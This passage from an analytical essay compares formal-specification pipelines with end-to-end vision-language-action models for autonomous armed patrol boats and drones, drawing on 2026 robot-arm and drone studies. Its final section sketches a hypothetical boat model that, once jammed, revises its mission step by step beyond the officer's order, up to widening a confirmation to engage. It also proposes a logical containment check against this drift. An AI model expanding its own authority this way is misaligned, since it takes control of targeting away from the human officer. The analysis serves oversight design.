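Limits need not differ between a single model that goes from words to motion and a translator that writes a formal specification, because the same monitor and weapon-control software can serve either design. For "report any landing craft", both designs depend on learned perception, so both need statistical evidence. The translator design has the advantage that engineers can test its detector separately.

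If a VLA model receives an approved formula, an officer could check the goal in the same way under both designs. The designs would still differ in how the goal is connected to the motion. If the model of the boat and its surroundings is correct, a planner's route through the forty search cells can be proven to cover them. For a VLA model given the same formula, coverage can only be measured as a success rate.

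The translator design and the VLA model also differ in kind in how the target can be checked. With a translator, a program can compare the target's class with a closed list before the boat leaves, but a VLA model has no such list to inspect. Designers could restore the list by requiring a separate, tested detector to assign every contact to an approved class before the boat may fire. This would add back part of the translator design.

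## Can translation pipelines perform as well as end-to-end control?

Critics of the translator design expect it to complete fewer missions than an end-to-end model, which would limit the value of being able to verify it. If the enemy lands troops from barges, the pipeline's vocabulary may not include barges. Each interface also discards information. A camera image may show soldiers on a ferry's deck, but the detector passes on only the label "ferry" and a score. People have to draw the chart and write the skills beforehand, and if conditions differ from the planner's model, the planner may find no valid action and stop. An end-to-end model could in principle use everything in the image and improvise.

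Defenders reply that a planner can keep track of its progress through many steps and needs little or no training data. It also applies rules exactly. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) explains that a planner with explicit rules enforces the conditions for each action, whereas a model acting directly has to infer them repeatedly. A finished specification can run on a small computer, and engineers can replace a poor detector without retraining everything else.

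### Planners and learned models on the same tasks

The most direct comparisons come from robot arms. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a vision-language model turns an instruction and a camera image into a symbolic goal, such as On(crackers, tray). A conventional planner then finds a sequence of actions and a collision-free path. The system is a translator with free-text targets, because the relation "On" is fixed but the object names are not. They compared it with π0.5-DROID, a VLA model fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations, while TiPToP used no robot training data.

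| Type of task | Trials per system | TiPToP successes | π0.5-DROID successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 40 | 22 | 27 |
| Ignore distracting objects | 45 | 27 | 12 |
| Interpret a description, such as "largest toy" | 40 | 26 | 10 |
| Complete several steps | 40 | 23 | 6 |
| All | 165 | 98 | 55 |

The planner's advantage grew with the complexity of the order. It was also larger when TiPToP's designers ran the trials (28 successes to 9, out of 40) than when an outside team did (42 to 27, out of 75). The remaining trials were simulated. TiPToP was faster in five of the six timed scenes and equally fast in the sixth. In successful runs it moved a packet of crackers to a tray in 14.9 seconds on average, including 7 seconds of perception and planning, while the VLA model took 32.2 seconds.

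TiPToP looked at the scene once and then carried out its plan without looking again, so it couldn't try again after dropping an object. It succeeded in only one of five attempts to put red cubes on a plate, while the VLA model succeeded every time. The pipeline also lost information at its interfaces, as critics expect. It represented each object by a simplified shape without hollows, which suits a box but not a banana. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced 55 failures: 31 to grasping, 13 to inaccurate shapes, 6 to the vision-language model and 5 to the planner. Engineers can repair these parts separately. Adding a whiteboard-wiping skill took less than a day.

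End-to-end models can outperform pipelines when they are trained on data from similar tasks. On a simulated benchmark of 9,000 episodes, the TiPToP pipeline scored 46.1% and the end-to-end model π0.5-DROID scored 13.6%, but a VLA model trained on simulator data from the same family of tasks scored 60.1%. A navy could collect comparable data for docking or routine transits, though it would have far less from a defended strait.

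*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a planner with π0, an older VLA model, on a simulated block version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The planner worked out the moves, and small learned controllers carried them out. The planner received the goal directly, so the experiment didn't test translation.

| Measure | Planner with learned control | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single moves completed | 99% | 87% |
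| Three-block puzzles completed | 95% | 34% |
| Four-block puzzles completed, with none in training | 78% | 0% |
| Demonstrations used | 50 | 300 |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours |

The three-block puzzle takes seven moves. If moves succeeded or failed independently, the single-move success rates would give 0.99⁷ ≈ 93% for the planner and 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% for π0, close to the measured results. Much of the gap on this puzzle could therefore come from clumsy movement rather than poor planning, and Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to execution. The four-block puzzle is better evidence for the planner, because π0 appeared to repeat the three-block solution it had learned.

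Adding a planner to a learned model does not guarantee improvement. A second version of π0 received correct instructions for each step, yet completed only 59.6% of single moves and none of the puzzles. The puzzle also has exact rules, which suit a planner unusually well.

### Systems that write code

Code-writing agents resemble translators, but they usually inspect the results of each program and write another, which makes them replanning models. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) tested one on 30 simulated tasks against three VLA models. Two, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero throughout. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions, the agent succeeded in about 20% of trials and the third model, π0.5, in 25%. When they instead changed the instruction to name a different object, the agent succeeded in 16% and π0.5 in less than 1%.

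Both designs scored low, but the second comparison is directly relevant to orders. A boat with π0.5's weakness might carry out the patrol it had practised instead of the one the officer ordered. The critics also have a point about hand-built skills, because code-writing models succeeded less often as Fu and colleagues replaced convenient functions with more basic ones.

Newer models do much better on a different set of tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of 75 simulated attempts, but its median attempt took 477 seconds. The other configurations scored between 2.7% and 49.3%. In some failed tasks, the robot had completed motions as commanded, so a controller's report of success is weak evidence that the task is done.

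### Do results from robot arms apply at sea?

Grasping was the largest source of TiPToP's failures, and a patrol boat doesn't grasp anything. Conventional autopilots also steer boats reliably already, which leaves less for a learned controller to improve. But an arm's camera can see a whole table of stationary objects, while most vessels in the strait are out of view when the patrol begins, and nearly all of them move. A marine pipeline would therefore have to keep updating its chart and route. This makes the arm experiments better evidence about how pipelines handle long sequences and precise wording than about how they handle a changing world.

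Drone studies come closer to the patrol, but none of the three below compared flights under a formal specification with flights under a VLA model on the same orders. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-billion-parameter VLA model aboard a commercial quadcopter, with orders to fly to one or two landmarks. In *AirNav* (2026), the best method was a learned navigation model, AirVLN-R1. *VLN on the Fly* (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) kept the stages separate: a small vision-language model picked one of nine regions of the image, a depth camera turned that region into a position, and a conventional planner found the path.

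| System | Real-world test | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlyV2 | Outdoor flights to landmarks | 48 of 100 |
| AirVLN-R1 | Indoor and outdoor navigation tasks | 53 of 200 |
| VLN on the Fly | Short indoor flights to a named object | 13 of 15 |
| VLN on the Fly | The same, with obstacles | 3 of 6 |

The pipeline's result of 13 out of 15 can't be compared with the outdoor results, because its flights were short and a motion-capture system in the room supplied the drone's position. Two of its three failures among obstacles were cautious ones, in which the safety software never accepted a goal, so the drone did not set off. In the third, the drone stopped 21 centimetres from the goal when the limit was 20.

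In simulation, OpenFlyV2 beat DualVLN, a learned system that separates high-level from low-level decisions, by 62.9% to 38.9% in familiar places and by 52.7% to 36.7% in new ones. Dividing a system into stages doesn't guarantee better performance. But DualVLN has no formal specification, so we can infer little from this result about how well a translation pipeline would follow rules such as "stay out of the fishing zone".

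A system can also reach a place without finding the right target. According to *RACO* (2026), most drone navigation methods are still scored on coordinates and aren't tested for whether they confuse the target with similar objects. Tayar and colleagues asked their vision-language model to find a fire extinguisher in recorded images that didn't contain one. The model correctly answered "not visible" 66% of the time. When it chose a region, it usually picked the one containing a rubbish bin. Their safety software would accept the bin if the model gave three matching answers in a row and the goal was inside the permitted area. If an order mentioned a landing craft and the strait contained none, a patrol boat built this way could present a ferry to the officer instead.

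### Delay and the radio link

Large models can recognise a moving target and still lose it because they respond slowly. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models flew drones by choosing one action at a time. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best average in simulation, 64.4%, but took 3.5 seconds per action. In real flights, it reached a stationary target in nine of ten attempts but failed all ten with a moving target. A two-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on drone actions took 0.6 seconds per action and succeeded in five of ten attempts with a moving target. The samples are small, and radio and video delays added to the models' response times.

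A model has more time to respond when the vehicles are ships. During a 3.5-second delay, a vessel moving at 20 knots covers 36 metres, which changes its bearing from a point a kilometre away by at most about two degrees. The same delay would matter much more to a boat avoiding a collision at close range.

Park and colleagues also tested splitting the work between a commander and pilots. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 50% of missions when it controlled four simulated drones itself, and 93.3% when it wrote orders for four faster models that each flew one drone. All nine models without special drone training did better as commanders than as pilots of the whole group. These results support separating slow decisions from fast ones. They don't show that the orders need a formal language, since the commander wrote ordinary sentences and revised them during the mission.

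A poor radio link strengthens the case for translating before departure. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) describes a field link of about 100 kilobits per second, which takes 8 seconds to send one small image. A remote model then takes another 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average to answer. A 1,000-character specification is about 8,000 bits, so it would take 0.08 seconds to send over the same link and would only need to be sent once. The officer could translate the order ashore with the largest available model, check the translation, and send the boat out without needing the model again.

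Translation can also be fast. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that TypeFly, a drone system that restricts a language model to a small command language, generates plans in under half a second, about a tenth of the time it takes to generate unrestricted code.

End-to-end control used to have a clear disadvantage when a drone had no link to the ground. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) reports that most language-guided drones relied on a ground computer, which made the link a single point of failure. The drone in *UAV-Flow++* (2026) still works this way and compensates for the delay by aiming at waypoints further along its path. OpenFlyV2 removes this dependence by running entirely on the drone, and it produces new waypoints ten times a second. The four rival navigation models in that study couldn't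 run on the same onboard computer.

Moving a model onto a vehicle's own computer can change its behaviour. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), the same model file ran about 12 to 17 times slower on a drone's computer than on a desktop machine, and some of its answers changed. Three of four other models never produced an answer on the drone's computer. Engineers therefore have to test the exact file on the exact hardware, whichever design they choose. A patrol boat has more space and power than a quadcopter, so it could carry a larger model.

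### Learned control beneath a specification

A hybrid system can use the specification for slow decisions and learned software for fast ones. For the patrol, the slow decisions are what to do, where to do it and which contacts to engage. Holding a course in waves and keeping a camera on a vessel require decisions many times a second.

A pipeline loses little by using learned motor control if the controller's inputs are narrow. In VLN on the Fly, a network with 2,084 parameters converts the planned position and the drone's own motion into motor commands. It receives no words or images, so it can't reinterpret the order or choose another target. However, engineers lose a conventional proof that the vehicle stays close to its planned path. The tracking error averaged 33 centimetres in the open flights, but that average doesn't limit the worst case. A wider safety margin and a separate monitor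 could protect a boundary such as the fishing zone.

Visual tracking is also fast, but a tracking error can transfer the officer's confirmation to the wrong vessel. Designers therefore need to decide what to hand to a learned model based on whether its inputs and outputs let it change the place, the target or the permission to fire, rather than on speed.

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid with wider inputs. The hybrid breaks an instruction into a sequence of steps and gives a VLA model the current step. This raised success on a real robot from 40% to 60%. The plan fixes the order of the steps, but the learned model still matches words to objects. On an armed boat, such a hybrid would therefore need the same separate target check as a pure VLA model.

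### Replanning without the officer

Jamming gives navies a reason to loosen the translator design. In its orchestrator contest, the Pentagon already asks for software that works with intermittent connectivity. A boat that keeps to its specification after losing contact may search empty water while troops land from barges a few miles away, but one with a language model aboard might change its plan. If an enemy's boats can do this, commanders will want the same ability. This argument rests on incentives, since no public record shows a navy abandoning a translator design for this reason. However, commercial systems such as Fury already revise plans during missions.

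Authority can move to the model gradually. Suppose the patrol boat loses its link at 15:00 and the model then makes four revisions:

| Time | Revision | Within the officer's order? |
|---|---|---|
| 15:10 | Search the northern cells first, because a landing craft was there | Yes |
| 15:40 | Skip the southern cells to stay near the landing craft | No |
| 16:20 | Follow the landing craft and return at 21:00 | No |
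| 17:00 | Treat the confirmation of one contact as covering its escorts | No |

Each revision follows plausibly from the one before, and a checker that looked only at syntax could accept all four. By 17:00 the boat would still have a formal specification, but the model would have written most of its important content. The behaviour-tree drone in *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (2025) has a related arrangement, with its language model on a remote server. Jamming would cut the drone off from that model, so designers have a reason to move it aboard.

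Logic can limit this drift. Let S be the specification that the officer approved and S′ the model's revision. The revision stays within the order if every trace that satisfies S′ also satisfies S. Software can test this by looking for a trace that satisfies

S′ ∧ ¬S.

If none exists, the revision only narrows the choices the officer left open. The change at 15:10 passes, and the other three fail. The boat must also lock the meaning of each proposition, because a model that could redraw the fishing zone could change what the formula permits without editing the formula itself.

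This test would prevent the boat from dropping any part of its mission, even a part that had become impossible. The officer could therefore approve some exceptions beforehand, such as permission to skip ten named cells if the link fails, and make the rules on engagement impossible to loosen. The model would then have some discretion within limits set by a person, but the boat would sometimes miss an opportunity outside those limits.

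Jamming may also leave replanning to the model least suited to it. In the drone-commander tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 80% of the hardest missions, while an untuned two-billion-parameter model succeeded in 10%. A larger computer aboard the boat would narrow this gap. The small model trained to fly drones completed only 3.3% of missions as a commander across all difficulty levels, so good piloting is not evidence of good judgement about the mission.

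Progress in language models should improve translation pipelines too. A better translator could recognise that "barges" has no matching class, ask the officer how to handle them, and write more contingency rules before departure. Conventional software could then apply those rules without a link. Better translation would not help with a tactic that first appears after the link fails, which is when a commander would most want the boat to replan itself.
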